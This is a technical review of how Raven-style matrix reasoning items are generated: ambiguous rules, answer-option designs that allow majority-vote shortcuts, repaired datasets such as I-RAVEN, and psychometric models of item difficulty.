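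For number, the program only has to pick the first value in each row. If it picks 1, 4 and 2, the rows are 1, 2, 3, then 4, 5, 6, then 2, 3, 4. For type, it picks three values, say 2, 4 and 5 (triangle, pentagon and hexagon), and puts them in a different order in each row. For colour, it picks two values in each row and adds them to get the third.

For size, the program draws nine values at random. Suppose the rows of the first draw are 3, 1, 4; 2, 4, 6; and 1, 4, 3. The top two rows happen to follow addition, because 3 + 1 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, so a solver would expect 5 in the last cell instead of 3. The program has to discard this draw and try again. The rows of the next draw, 3, 6, 1; 2, 2, 5; and 6, 1, 4, show no such pattern.

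The finished grid lists number, type, colour and size for each cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 5, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 1 |
| Middle row | 4, 5, 6, 2 | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 6, 2, 8, 5 |
| Bottom row | 2, 4, 3, 6 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | **4, 5, 7, 4** |

The top-left cell shows one very light triangle. The program hides the bottom-right cell, and the answer is four hexagons in shade 7. Their size was chosen at random, so no solver could work it out, and hexagons of any size should count as correct.

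This does little harm if solvers choose from a list and size doesn't decide between the options, but it causes trouble if they have to draw the answer. For this reason, *Abstracting Concept-Changing Rules for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrix Problems* (2023), which deals with models that produce their own answers, removes the noise from the figures in RAVEN's three grid layouts. Xu, Vaidya and colleagues (2023) kept the noise in *Abstract Visual Reasoning*. Their program picked the right option for 93.2 percent of items in I-RAVEN, a version of RAVEN with new wrong options, but when it had to produce its own answers, they matched the stored answers by only 67.7 percent on average. They suggest that the random attributes could explain the gap.

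### How many grids one rule gives

The distribution of three in this example has each value once in every row and once in every column. Mathematicians call such a grid a *Latin square*. For an attribute with ten values, we can count all the grids of this kind:

- There are 120 ways to choose three values out of ten.
- The top row can have the three values in any of 6 orders.
- The middle row must not repeat a value in any column, which leaves 2 orders.
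- The bottom row then has only 1 possible order.

This gives 6 × 2 = 12 arrangements for each choice of values, and 120 × 12 = 1,440 grids in total. If a second attribute independently follows the same kind of rule, there are about 2 million possible grids, all with the same two rules.

A looser rule gives more grids. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) describes RAVEN's version of the rule as putting the three values in a different order in each row. If that is the only condition, the rows have 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 arrangements, and the total rises to 14,400 grids. Some of the extra grids have more than one answer.

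### When the visible cells fit several rules

An item is *ambiguous* if different rules fit its complete rows and lead to different answers. The table shows four grids for a single attribute and the answer each rule gives. Here, distribution of three requires only that every row contain the same three values.

| Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Progression | Addition | Distribution of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
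| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, ? | Doesn't fit | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, ? | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, ? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, ? | 4 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

In the first grid, a solver can add the first two numbers and answer 5, or notice that every row contains 1, 2 and 3 and answer 1. The generator stores the answer for the rule it drew, but the solver can't tell from the grid which rule that was. The second grid has three possible answers.

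The third grid has only one answer, 3, but several rules lead to it, and a solver can even get it by copying the number above the gap. If the generator picked addition and stored it as the item's rule label, a correct response would give very little evidence that the solver had used addition.

A progression row with the values a, a + d and a + 2d also follows addition if a + (a + d) = a + 2d, which means that a = d. For a step of 1 the only such row is 1, 2, 3, and for a step of 2 it is 2, 4, 6. The rules are ambiguous to a solver only if both complete rows fit both, so the two rows must be identical. A progression and a distribution of three can likewise be confused only when the complete rows are identical, because three values can rise by the same step in only one order.

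Addition and distribution of three clash when both complete rows contain the same three values and end with the largest. This can't happen in a Latin square, because its right-hand column never repeats a value. The same argument works for subtraction. A designer can therefore prevent all these clashes by making every distribution of three a Latin square and, under addition and subtraction, never using the same three values in both of the top two rows.

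Real datasets contain such clashes. Xu and colleagues' program looks for patterns that the top two rows share and picks the option that continues the most of them. On some I-RAVEN items, two options tied. In one, both complete rows show a circle, a hexagon and a pentagon. In RAVEN's ordering of types, each shape is one step below the last, and the stored answer continues this progression. Another option instead completes the same set of three shapes. The two answers differ whenever the bottom row starts with a different shape. If it started with a hexagon and a pentagon, for instance, the progression would give a square and the set would give a circle.

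Their other example is less convincing. The first two cells of each row add up to the third, which gives the stored answer. Every cell also contains one or two shapes, a pattern that Xu and colleagues call natural for people, and a second option fits it. But only the stored answer fits the addition rule, and it fits the "one or two shapes" pattern too, so that pattern gives no reason to prefer the second option.

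The exact definition of a rule also affects the number of answers. In PGM, a progression only has to rise, so a bottom row that starts with 2 and 4 could continue with any value from 5 upwards. The answer is then unique only if just one of the listed options fits. RAVEN's progressions use equal steps, so the answer has to be 6.

No check can rule out every conceivable rule. Yang and colleagues point out that, mathematically, every unary relation is also binary and every binary relation is also ternary, so a solver allowed to use any formula can always find one that connects three cells. An item has a single answer only relative to a limited list of rules, and test takers may consider rules that are not on that list.

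A designer can also choose rules that give the same answer whether the solver works along the rows or down the columns. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* describes 2×2 items of this type. A figure turns clockwise by 90 degrees from left to right and by 45 degrees from top to bottom, so the missing figure has turned by 135 degrees in total.

### Two formulas in TACIT

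*TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) presents ten kinds of visual puzzle for AI models, including 600 matrices. Each cell contains one to four copies of a shape, and the attributes are shape, colour, size, rotation and count. Each matrix follows one of two formulas.

In the easy and medium items, the column alone determines the value of an attribute, so all three rows are identical, as in the third grid of the table above. The missing value is the same as the one above it. A solver could describe the item as a progression, a distribution of three, or columns that don't change. The medium items have two such rules, but copying the cell above solves both if the remaining attributes don't vary.

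In the hard items, the value depends on (row + column) mod 3, the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. If we number the rows and columns from 0 to 2, the formula gives this grid:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 0 | ? |

The missing value is 1, because (2 + 2) mod 3 = 1. The grid is a Latin square, so the clashes described above can't occur.

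The hard items have three rules of this type, for example one each for colour, size and count. If all three attributes depend on the same remainder, cells with the same remainder are identical, so the item contains only three different pictures. The rows are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A and the blank cell. The answer is B, an exact copy of the top middle picture. A solver can treat each picture as a unit without noticing that three attributes vary, so three rules may require little more reasoning than one.

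Using a different formula for one of the attributes would solve this problem. The formula (row + 2 × column) mod 3 also produces a Latin square, and all nine cells differ when one attribute follows it and the other follows the original formula. The solver then has to work out the two attributes separately. Half of the 12 arrangements of a Latin square follow each formula, so a generator that picks arrangements at random for two attributes will make them change together about half the time unless it checks for this.

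Rotation needs its own check because two cells can have different codes but look identical. Medeiros turns shapes in steps of 90 degrees, which doesn't change how a square or a circle looks. Medeiros describes a search that confirms there is only one solution for the benchmark's logic grids, a separate kind of puzzle, but does not mention such a search when describing the matrices.

### Wang and Su's conditions

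Wang and Su laid down formal conditions for a sound item. They start with all the relations that hold in the top row and all those that hold in the middle row. The relations that appear in both lists, and that the bottom row can also satisfy, are the item's *constraints*. An item is *well-formed* if it meets three conditions:

- *Prerequisite.* The item has at least one constraint.
- *Correctness.* Exactly one option satisfies all the constraints.
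- *Necessity.* If a solver overlooks any constraint, at least two options still fit.

The definition excludes ambiguous items because it covers every relation that holds in the rows, including any the program produced by accident. In the grid with rows 1, 2, 3, then 2, 1, 3, then 2, 3 and a gap, addition and distribution of three are both constraints. Addition requires 5 and distribution of three requires 1, so no option satisfies both and the item fails the correctness condition.

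Wang and Su's program doesn't fully apply this definition. It draws rules at random and builds the grid from them, and their argument that the result is well-formed assumes the drawn rules are the only constraints. They forbid noise that adds another legal pattern. But their program puts the values of a consistent union in an arbitrary order, so it could by chance produce 1, 2, 3 in both complete rows. If the bottom row then started with 2 and 3, the missing value would be 4 under a progression and 1 under the union.

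When two rules govern separate figures, the solver has to know which figure in one cell belongs with which figure in the next, so the program also marks the figures of each rule with a shared feature, or *tag*. In Wang and Su's opening example, each row has an arrow, a wave and a curve among its vertical elements and a line, an arrow and a wave among its horizontal ones. Arrows and waves occur in both sets, so the solver can tell which rule they belong to only by their direction.

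### The study with 24 people

Wang and Su compared their items with real ones from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. They recruited 24 volunteers at their university, from undergraduates to faculty members, and gave each person 30 real and 30 generated items, with 30 minutes for each set. Half the volunteers started with the real items. The generated items came from a pool of 200, had no noise, and used numbers and types of rules similar to those in the real items.

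The researchers tested whether error rates on the generated and real items were *equivalent*, meaning that they differed by less than a set margin. To set the margin, they split the real items at random into halves and measured how far the error rates on the two halves could differ. The margin was 8.9 percentage points for items with one rule, 13.9 for two rules and 24.2 for three. The generated items passed at all three levels.

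This is reasonably strong evidence of similar difficulty for one-rule items, but weak evidence for three-rule items, where a gap of 20 points could still have counted as equivalent. The study also doesn't show that every item had a single answer, because a few ambiguous items among the 200 generated would hardly have changed the average error rate.

The same volunteers later solved 30 generated items with added noise. They made significantly more errors than on noise-free items with the same number of rules, except on items with three rules, where error rates were already very high. The extra errors may come from having to ignore irrelevant changes, as intended, or from noise that accidentally made another answer seem correct. Error rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

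### What a perfect solver proves

Zhang and colleagues checked RAVEN with a program instead of people. Their solver receives the items as lists of values, without pictures, and has access to the rules. It counts how many constraints each of the eight options satisfies and picks the option with the highest count. It scored 100 percent in all seven layouts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exactly one option in every item satisfies all the constraints.

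The result is useful because it rules out many programming errors, such as a wrong option that also obeys the rules or a stored answer that breaks one. But it is hard to reconcile with the ties Xu and colleagues found, since I-RAVEN has the same grids as RAVEN. One likely reason is that the solver tests the options against the rules the generator drew, whereas Xu and colleagues' program has to find the patterns in the rows, as a person would. A solver given a progression rule doesn't check whether a distribution of three also fits. The options also differ between the two datasets, and a second answer causes a tie only if it is among them.

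A stricter check would use only the eight visible cells. For each attribute, the program tries every rule on its list, along the rows and down the columns, and keeps those that fit the complete lines. It then uses each one to predict the missing cell. If the answers differ, the program discards the values and draws new ones. If several rules give the same answer, it can keep the item but should record them all, so that nobody later counts the item as a test of only one rule. With a handful of rules and attributes, this takes very little computing time.

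Such a check is even more important for items without answer options, because the designer can't exclude a second valid answer by leaving it off the list. Koch and colleagues, who generated items of this kind, used their algorithm to look for the intended rules. Finding those doesn't show that no other rule fits, so a designer also has to test for other rules.

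## Writing the answer options

Once the visible cells lead to a single answer, the program has to write the wrong options. If they look nothing like the answer, solvers can pick out the answer by its resemblance to the grid. If they all resemble the answer in the same way, solvers can find it without looking at the grid, as happened with RAVEN.

### RAVEN's options and the majority vote

RAVEN's program makes every wrong option by copying the right answer and changing one attribute. Yang and colleagues note that this keeps the options as confusing as possible, because a solver who ignores any rule is left with more than one option that fits. Wang and Su made their wrong options the same way, in keeping with their condition that every constraint be necessary.

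Suppose that the right answer is three pentagons in shade 5 and size 4. A set of options in RAVEN's style might look like this:

| Option | Number | Type | Shade | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | Pentagon | 8 | 4 |
| C | 1 | Pentagon | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | Circle | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | Pentagon | 5 | 4 |
| F | 3 | Pentagon | 1 | 4 |
| G | 3 | Square | 5 | 4 |
| H | 4 | Pentagon | 5 | 4 |

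A test taker can solve this item without the grid by choosing the most common value of each attribute. Six of the eight options have three shapes, six have pentagons, six have shade 5 and seven have size 4. Only option E has all four of these values, and E is the correct answer.

This majority vote works on almost any set of this kind. The seven wrong options all differ from each other, so if several of them change the shade, each has a different new shade. Every wrong shade therefore appears once, and the correct shade appears in all the remaining options. The vote fails only if all seven wrong options change the same attribute, because then every value of that attribute appears once.

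A solver can choose the option most like the others without identifying the attributes. Option E differs from each of the other seven in one attribute, for a total of 7 differences. Option A has 13, and the remaining options have 12 each.

### The context-blind test

Researchers can check for such giveaways by training a network on the options alone and comparing its score with chance, which is 12.5 percent for eight options. Barrett and colleagues ran this context-blind test on PGM because a strong model can learn regularities in the options and ignore the question. Their blind network, a standard image-recognition model called ResNet-50, scored 22.4 percent. The same type of network scored 42.0 percent when it also saw the grids, so the grids account for 19.6 of the 29.5 points by which it beat chance.

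RAVEN did far worse on the test. According to Yang and colleagues, two research teams reported in 2021 that networks trained only on its options scored from just over 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The same networks scored lower when trained on complete items, perhaps because the grids made the shortcut harder to find. The best options-only networks also outscored the people RAVEN's creators tested, who averaged 84 percent according to *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022).

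RAVEN scores can still be meaningful, because some networks look at the grid with one option at a time, score it and then pick the option with the highest score. These networks can't count votes because they never compare the options directly, which is why Odouard and Mitchell trained two of them on the original RAVEN. The best network that Barrett and colleagues built for PGM also works this way. A high score on the original RAVEN is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the network handled the options.

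The test also can't detect shortcuts that use a small part of the grid. In TACIT's easy items, for example, a solver can answer by copying the cell above the gap, but a network given only the options can't use this shortcut.

### Two repairs

The two teams that found the problem each released a new version of RAVEN that kept the grids and replaced the answer options. Yang and colleagues compare the versions by drawing each option as a point and joining two points if the options differ in one attribute. For the original RAVEN, this produces a star, with the right answer in the middle and a line from it to each wrong option.

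In I-RAVEN, every option is joined to exactly three others, so no option stands out. Repeated halving produces such a set:

1. Choose three attributes, and one wrong value for each. In the example, these could be four shapes instead of three, squares instead of pentagons, and shade 8 instead of 5.
2. Give half of the eight options the right number and the other half the wrong one.
3. Within each half, give half of the options the right type and the rest the wrong one.
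4. Split each of the resulting pairs in the same way by shade.

The answer options are all eight combinations of the two numbers, two types and two shades. Each value appears in four options, so a majority vote on any attribute ends in a tie.

RAVEN-FAIR uses random branching. The program starts with the right answer, copies it and changes one attribute. It then picks one of the existing options at random, copies it and changes one attribute, and repeats this until there are eight options. Some wrong options therefore differ from the right answer in two or more attributes, and the right answer is no longer always the option that has the most in common with the others.

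The correct answer is still in the middle more often than chance would predict, because the program can copy it at every step but has fewer chances to copy later options. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single RAVEN-FAIR item is sound but the dataset as a whole is not, because a solver who sees enough items could learn to pick the option with the most connections.

We can estimate how much this could earn. The first wrong option is always a copy of the right answer, and from then on the program is equally likely to copy either of them. Nobody can tell the two apart from the branching alone, so no such strategy can be right more than half the time. The best strategy is to choose the option at the balance point of the tree, where no branch holds more than four of the other options. Its success rate depends on the largest branch that grows from the right answer:

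- The largest branch has five, six or seven options with chances of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, which add up to 51 percent. The balance point is then a wrong option.
- The largest branch has exactly four options with a chance of 1/4. The right answer and one wrong option are then equally good guesses.
- In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the right answer is the only balance point.

The strategy therefore succeeds 24 + 12.5 = 36.5 percent of the time, almost three times the chance rate. This assumes that the solver can see the whole tree, which is not quite true. For instance, two options made by changing the shade of the same option also differ from each other only in shade, so the picture has extra lines.

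Two networks trained without the grids scored below 20 percent on both repaired versions. On RAVEN-FAIR, 36.5 percent might be possible without the grids, so a low blind score doesn't rule out a clue in the options that the networks missed.

Yang and colleagues think a blind score slightly above 12.5 percent is reasonable, because wrong options have to resemble the right answer to be tempting. But the options in I-RAVEN resemble each other closely, and their arrangement doesn't reveal the answer. A blind network could beat chance there only by using something else, such as the values themselves. Under an addition rule, for example, the last cell in a row has the largest value, so preferring larger numbers could raise the network's score slightly above chance.

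### What partial knowledge earns

A drawback of balanced options is that they reward solvers who understand only part of an item. Each rule a solver finds eliminates half of the remaining options, whereas in the original RAVEN it eliminates only the one or two options that change its attribute. The table compares an I-RAVEN set, which varies three attributes, with the eight options A to H above, which vary four. It assumes that the solver uses only the grid to eliminate options, then guesses among those that still fit.

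| Rules found | Chance of success, balanced set | Chance of success, options A to H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 14–17% |
| 2 | 50% | 20–25% |
| 3 | 100% | 33–50% |
| 4 | – | 100% |

These guesses can add a lot to a score. Suppose a solver finds each of the three rules half the time, independently of the others, and otherwise guesses between the two values. The solver then gets each attribute right 75 percent of the time and all three right about 42 percent of the time (0.75³), but finds all three rules in only 12.5 percent of items.

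Different kinds of solvers can also get the same score. A solver who always finds two of the three rules scores 50 percent, and so does one who fully solves three items in seven and guesses blindly on the others, since 3/7 + 4/7 × 1/8 = 1/2. Their wrong answers can distinguish them. The first solver's wrong answers always have just one wrong attribute. Of the seven wrong options, three have one wrong attribute, three have two and one has three, so only 43 percent of a blind guesser's wrong answers have just one.

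A second drawback is that eight balanced options can test only three attributes. Every RAVEN item has at least four rules, counting constants. If all eight options have the same size, for example, test-takers don't need to work out the rule for size. To make four rules necessary and keep the options balanced, a designer needs at least 16 options. Each option must have another that differs from it only in number, another that differs only in type, and so on for all four attributes. Starting from any option and changing one attribute at a time therefore produces all 16 combinations of two values for four attributes.

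### The same vote on TACIT

Medeiros wrote the options for the TACIT matrices in 2026, several years after the problem with RAVEN became known, but they have the same structure as RAVEN's. Each item has one right answer and four wrong ones, each of which changes exactly one attribute of the right answer. The program cycles through shape, colour, rotation and count so that the set covers all four. This is meant to produce near misses that a solver cannot dismiss for superficial reasons.

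Suppose the right answer is two red triangles pointing up. The wrong options could be two red squares, two blue triangles, two red triangles pointing sideways and three red triangles. Four of the five options show two shapes, four show red, four show triangles and four have the same rotation as the right answer. Only the right answer has the most common number, color, shape and rotation.

By this reasoning, a solver that compares the options and ignores the grid should get every item right, while random guessing would score 20 percent. This prediction rests on the published description of the options, and the program could contain a safeguard that the description leaves out. Medeiros reports no scores for any model. A network trained on thousands of these items would probably learn the shortcut, as networks did on RAVEN, whereas a model that sees the items only as a test would have to find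 it without that training.

The description suggests two smaller problems. No wrong option changes the size, so solvers who choose from the list can ignore any rule for size. A wrong option made by turning a square or circle would be a second correct answer, unless the program checks for this.

Medeiros argues that wrong options help diagnose errors when each differs from the answer in one attribute, because a model that keeps choosing the wrong colour must have a specific weakness. A balanced set also shows which attributes the solver got wrong, but it stops the solver from finding the answer by picking the most common value of each attribute. With two values per attribute, three attributes give eight options and two give four.

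### Options that show what went wrong

Other designers base the wrong options on mistakes that people make. The matRiks package uses four types of error that researchers drew from the manuals for Raven's tests. Its developers, Epifania and colleagues, believe it is the first tool to generate options from such a list. The table applies these types to the example item at the start of this report, whose answer is five circles.

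| Error type | What the solver picks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A copy of a cell next to the gap | Four triangles, from the cell to the left |
| Difference | Something unlike any cell in the grid | An all-black cell |
| Wrong principle | A result of some other rule, such as a copy of a distant cell | Three triangles, from the top-right cell |
| Incomplete correlate | The right answer with one feature changed | Five squares |

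The package can make ten wrong options for each item: three repetitions, one difference, two wrong principles and four incomplete correlates. The user then chooses which to show. Some options don't work for every item. If the only rule runs down the columns, the cell to the left of the gap is identical to the answer and can't serve as a wrong option. If an item has only one layer of figures, there is no element to leave out. In both cases the program prints a warning and covers the unusable option with a thick black cross, so the user doesn't include it by accident.

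The types can overlap. In the example, the cell diagonally above the gap contains three circles, which differ from the answer only in number. A solver who picks three circles may have copied a nearby cell, or found the shape rule but missed the counting rule. The package prevents some of this overlap by choosing between the top-left and top-right cells for the wrong-principle copy. But in an item with a single rule along the rows, the neighbour to the left always differs from the answer in just one feature, so choosing it could be either type of error.

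Researchers also have to compare error counts with the number of options for each type of error. In the package's tutorial, the wrong answers are two repetitions, two wrong principles, one difference and two incomplete correlates. Someone who guesses at random would, on average, make a repetition error in two of every seven mistakes, so only a higher share suggests a habit of copying.

The choice of options also determines whether a majority vote works. With all four incomplete correlates and three other options, each feature of the right answer appears in at least four of the eight options, and voting will nearly always succeed. With only two incomplete correlates, as in the tutorial, each feature is guaranteed to appear in only two options, so other values can win the vote. The older Sandia software similarly mixes several kinds of wrong option. According to Yang and colleagues, a wrong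 option can be a cell from the grid, a new mixture of features, or a random alteration of a cell, the right answer or another wrong option.

### Language errors and reasoning errors

*Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of diagnostic options to sentences. Each item presents seven sentences that follow a pattern, and the solver chooses the eighth. In one type of item, the subject switches between singular and plural from one sentence to the next, and other nouns come between the subject and the verb. If the seventh sentence is "The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken", the correct eighth is "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken".

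| Option | Subject | First noun after it | Second noun after it | Verb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | computers | programs | experiment | are | None |
| 2 | computers | programs | and experiment | are | Wrong structure |
| 3 | computers | programs | – | are | Sequence |
| 4 | computers | program | experiment | are | Sequence |
| 5 | computers | programs | experiments | are | Sequence |
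| 6 | computers | programs | experiments | is | Grammar |
| 7 | computers | program | experiments | is | Grammar |
| 8 | computers | programs | experiment | is | Grammar |

Options 3 to 5 are correct English but break the pattern of the sequence. Options 6 to 8 are ungrammatical because the verb doesn't match the subject. A solver with perfect grammar and no grasp of the sequence would rule out options 6 to 8, guess among the other five, and be right 20 percent of the time.

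Merlo and colleagues found errors of roughly this kind when they trained small networks on 2,000 items, with each sentence converted into a list of numbers by one of two older language models. In all four languages they tested (English, French, Italian and Romanian), the most common mistakes were choosing options 4 and 5. They concluded that the networks had learned the grammar but not the logic of the sequence, though networks using one of the two language models also made a few true grammar errors. On items about verbs such as "break", when the answer was of the form "The vase broke", networks often chose "The student broke", which has the right structure but the wrong participant as its subject. These results are from small networks and are weak evidence of how today's large language models would do.

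A majority vote also finds the correct answer in the table above. All eight options have "computers", six have "programs", five have "are", four have "experiment" and only one has "and", so option 1 wins. The networks in the study couldn't exploit this directly, because they predicted the eighth sentence from the other seven and then picked the closest option, but a model that reads all the options together could.

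### Options in IMak and "no answer is correct"

The IMak package combines right and wrong values systematically, in a way that depends on the number of rules in the item. The table shows the eight main options and the chance of success for a solver who has missed one rule and guesses among the options that still fit.

| Rules in the item | How the program makes the options | Chance of success with one rule missed |
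|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four values for the rule, times two for an attribute without a rule | 25% |
| 2 | Three values for each rule, minus one of the nine combinations | 33% or 50% |
| 3 | Two values for each rule | 50% |
| 4 | Two values for each rule, minus eight of the 16 combinations | 100% |

The scheme for three rules is the same as I-RAVEN's. The scheme for four rules is flawed because a solver who has found any three of the rules can identify the answer without the fourth. To balance right and wrong values, the program removes every combination with exactly three right values or exactly three wrong ones. This leaves the right answer, six options with two right values and one with none, so no wrong option fits three of the rules. By Wang and Su's standard, no single rule in such an item is necessary.

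Balanced options protect against voting, where a solver picks the most common value of each attribute. In the four-rule set, the correct value of each attribute appears in four of the eight options. Every option also differs from six others in two attributes and from one other in all four, so the right answer doesn't stand out.

IMak adds two further options, "no answer is correct" and "I don't know". Yang and colleagues think these encourage people to work out the answer instead of eliminating options. For this to work, "no answer is correct" has to be the right choice in some items, where the program replaces the true answer with another wrong option. But *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* advises caution about doing this in difficult items, because earlier work found problems with reliability. One likely cause is that someone who makes an unusual mistake,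 and can't find the resulting figure on the list, will choose "no answer is correct" and get the point.

A person who chooses "I don't know" gives up the chance of a lucky guess, so a cautious person can score lower than a bold one who knows just as much. On eight items that neither can solve, the bold person gains about one point on average by guessing among the eight main options.

### Asking the solver to build the answer

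All these difficulties come from the list of options, so some designers remove it. *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices* (2016) distinguishes two ways of solving a matrix. In *constructive matching*, people work out the missing figure and then look for it among the options. In *response elimination*, they compare the options with the grid and cross out those that don't fit. Only constructive matching requires a full understanding of the rules.

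The study had people construct the solution on a computer, so there were no options to eliminate. As its title states, preventing elimination improved *convergent validity*, which is how closely scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, here general intelligence. *Manipulate Me* also reports higher convergent validity for a format without wrong options. It attributes this to people no longer being able to use elimination and to the items covering a wider range of difficulty, so the benefit may not come entirely from the change in strategy.

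Having test takers construct their answers almost eliminates lucky guesses. If each of the 20 graphic elements in Koch and colleagues' test can be present or absent, there are 2^20 possible answers, just over a million. People who understand part of the item can still guess the rest, but they have to choose from far more than two values.

Constructed answers also show more clearly which rules a person found. Suppose the answer is five large black circles and someone draws five large white ones. The number, type and size are right, but the colour is wrong. In a balanced set of options, half of the solvers who miss the colour rule would pick the right colour by luck, and a scorer would credit them with knowing the rule. Scoring only whether the whole drawing is right loses this advantage, so the test should record each attribute separately.

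TACIT has a second track in which the model draws the missing cell. A program compares the drawing with the stored answer using the *structural similarity index*, a measure of how alike two images are. The drawing passes if it scores at least 0.997, where 1 means identical. Medeiros chose this threshold to allow for small differences in how software draws the same figure. The threshold could still reject a drawing with the right shapes in slightly different places, and that failure would reflect the model's drawing more than its reasoning.

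Medeiros proposes subtracting each model's drawing score from its multiple-choice score and taking a large gap as a sign that the model can recognise solutions but not construct them. If the majority vote works as derived above, a large gap could also mean that the model found the answers by comparing the options. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could give the model the five options without the grid and see how often it still picks the right one.

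## Setting and predicting difficulty

The answer options affect an item's difficulty because a solver who has found only some of the rules can eliminate options and guess. The grid affects difficulty in more ways, most of which a generator can vary separately. Test developers use this control to make items easier or harder, and they hope to predict a new item's difficulty from its features.

### What a designer can change

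The example item at the start of this report has a counting rule and a shape rule. A designer who wanted a harder version could change several things:

- *The number of rules.* The shapes could also get darker from left to right.
- *The type of rule.* An XOR on the positions of the shapes could replace the counting rule.
- *The direction.* One rule could run along the rows and another down the columns.
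- *The noise.* The sizes of the shapes could vary at random.
- *The drawing.* The shapes could overlap, or two of them could merge into a single outline.

Adding rules is the best-supported way to make items harder. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* describes a study in which 307 people solved 23 generated items online. The more rules an item had, the fewer people solved it (a correlation of −0.60) and the longer they took (a correlation of 0.83). *A Flexible and Customizable Method for Assessing Cognitive Abilities* reports laboratory experiments in which puzzles became harder as more of their six features changed. The main evidence on noise in matrices is Wang and Su's small study, in which noise usually led to more errors.

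We know less about how a rule's type and direction affect its difficulty. Epifania and colleagues expect set operations to be harder than changes in a figure's appearance, because the psychologist Jean Piaget placed formal logic late in children's development. They also expect diagonal rules, which change a feature along both the rows and the columns, to be harder, though they think this effect may depend on the solver's age. They present these ideas as hypotheses for test designers to check and say nobody can state a rule's exact difficulty in advance.

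Grid size seems to affect difficulty less than the type of rule, its direction and the number of layers of figures. Epifania and colleagues report this from a 2025 study of their own matrix test, in which 3×3 items were not inherently harder than 2×2 items. A 3×3 grid has more cells to look at, but it also gives the solver two complete rows to learn from, while a 2×2 grid gives only one. Designers can easily confuse the effect of grid size with these other effects. For example, the matRiks package can only produce set operations in 3×3 grids, so its 3×3 items might be harder just because they contain harder rules.

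### Finding rules and keeping track of them

Carpenter and colleagues traced the difficulty of Raven's items to two mental processes. In *correspondence finding*, the solver works out which figures match from one cell to the next and how they change. In *goal management*, the solver remembers the rules found so far while looking for the others, then combines them to produce the answer.

*Item Generation*, Loe's slides from the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, links each process to a feature that a designer can vary. More rules make goal management harder, which puts a load on working memory. More abstract rules make correspondences harder to find. In a progression, for instance, every figure has a visible partner in the next cell, while in a distribution of two the solver has to match a figure with an empty place.

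Embretson thought that this account left out an earlier step, because solvers have to make out the figures before they can compare them. She added three features of the drawing:

- *Overlay.* Figures lie on top of each other.
- *Fusion.* Two separate figures look like one.
- *Distortion.* Matching figures in different cells have different, altered outlines.

She then used these features, together with the number and abstractness of the rules, to predict the difficulty of the items in Raven's advanced test. In a second version, she replaced the number and abstractness of the rules with a single measure, *memory load*. It reflects Carpenter and colleagues' view that solvers try complex rules only after simple ones fail. Each rule has a level, and an item's memory load is the sum of its rules' levels. If a progression is at level 2 and a distribution of three at level 4, an item with two progressions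 has a load of 4 and an item with one of each has a load of 6, even though both have two rules.

The two versions predicted difficulty about equally well, scoring 0.79 and 0.81 on a measure where 1 would be perfect, so the data could not show whether the number of rules matters in itself or because solvers have to work through more failed attempts. In both versions, the rules mattered more than the drawing.

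### The Rasch model and the LLTM

The share of people who solve an item is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it depends on who took the test. An item that 60 percent of engineering students solve might defeat most ten-year-olds. The *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the two by giving each person an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, β. The chance that the person solves the item depends only on the gap between them:

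P = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β))

The chance of a correct answer is 50 percent when the person's ability equals the item's difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, and 27 percent when it is one unit lower.

The Rasch model needs answers to every item, since each item has its own β. The *linear logistic test model* (LLTM), which Gerhard Fischer developed in the 1970s, replaces the separate difficulties with a sum:

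β = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c

Here η₁ is the difficulty of one component, such as an addition rule, and q₁ is the number of times the item contains it. The constant c is the same for all items. Once researchers have estimated the component difficulties from one set of items, they can calculate the difficulty of a new item that combines the same components, if the model is right. A table called a *Q-matrix* records the q values of all the items, and a generator can fill it in automatically from the rules it used.

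Adding to β lowers some people's chance of success more than others'. If a component adds 1.1 units, a 90 percent chance of success drops to 75 percent, a 50 percent chance to 25 percent, and a 10 percent chance to about 4 percent. In each case the odds of success fall to about a third of what they were.

The Rasch model and the LLTM also assume that all items separate strong from weak solvers equally well. Embretson dropped this assumption and gave each item a *discrimination*, which says how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In the formula, the discrimination multiplies the gap between θ and β. From answers to 90 items, she estimated this equation for difficulty:

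β = −2.142 + 0.715 × (number of rules) + 0.784 × (abstract rules) − 0.748 × (fusion) − 0.373 × (distortion)

Every feature except the number of rules is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. An item with one concrete rule has a difficulty of −1.43, and one with four rules, at least one of them abstract, has a difficulty of 1.50. Fusion has a negative weight, so fused figures made an item easier, by slightly more than removing a rule would.

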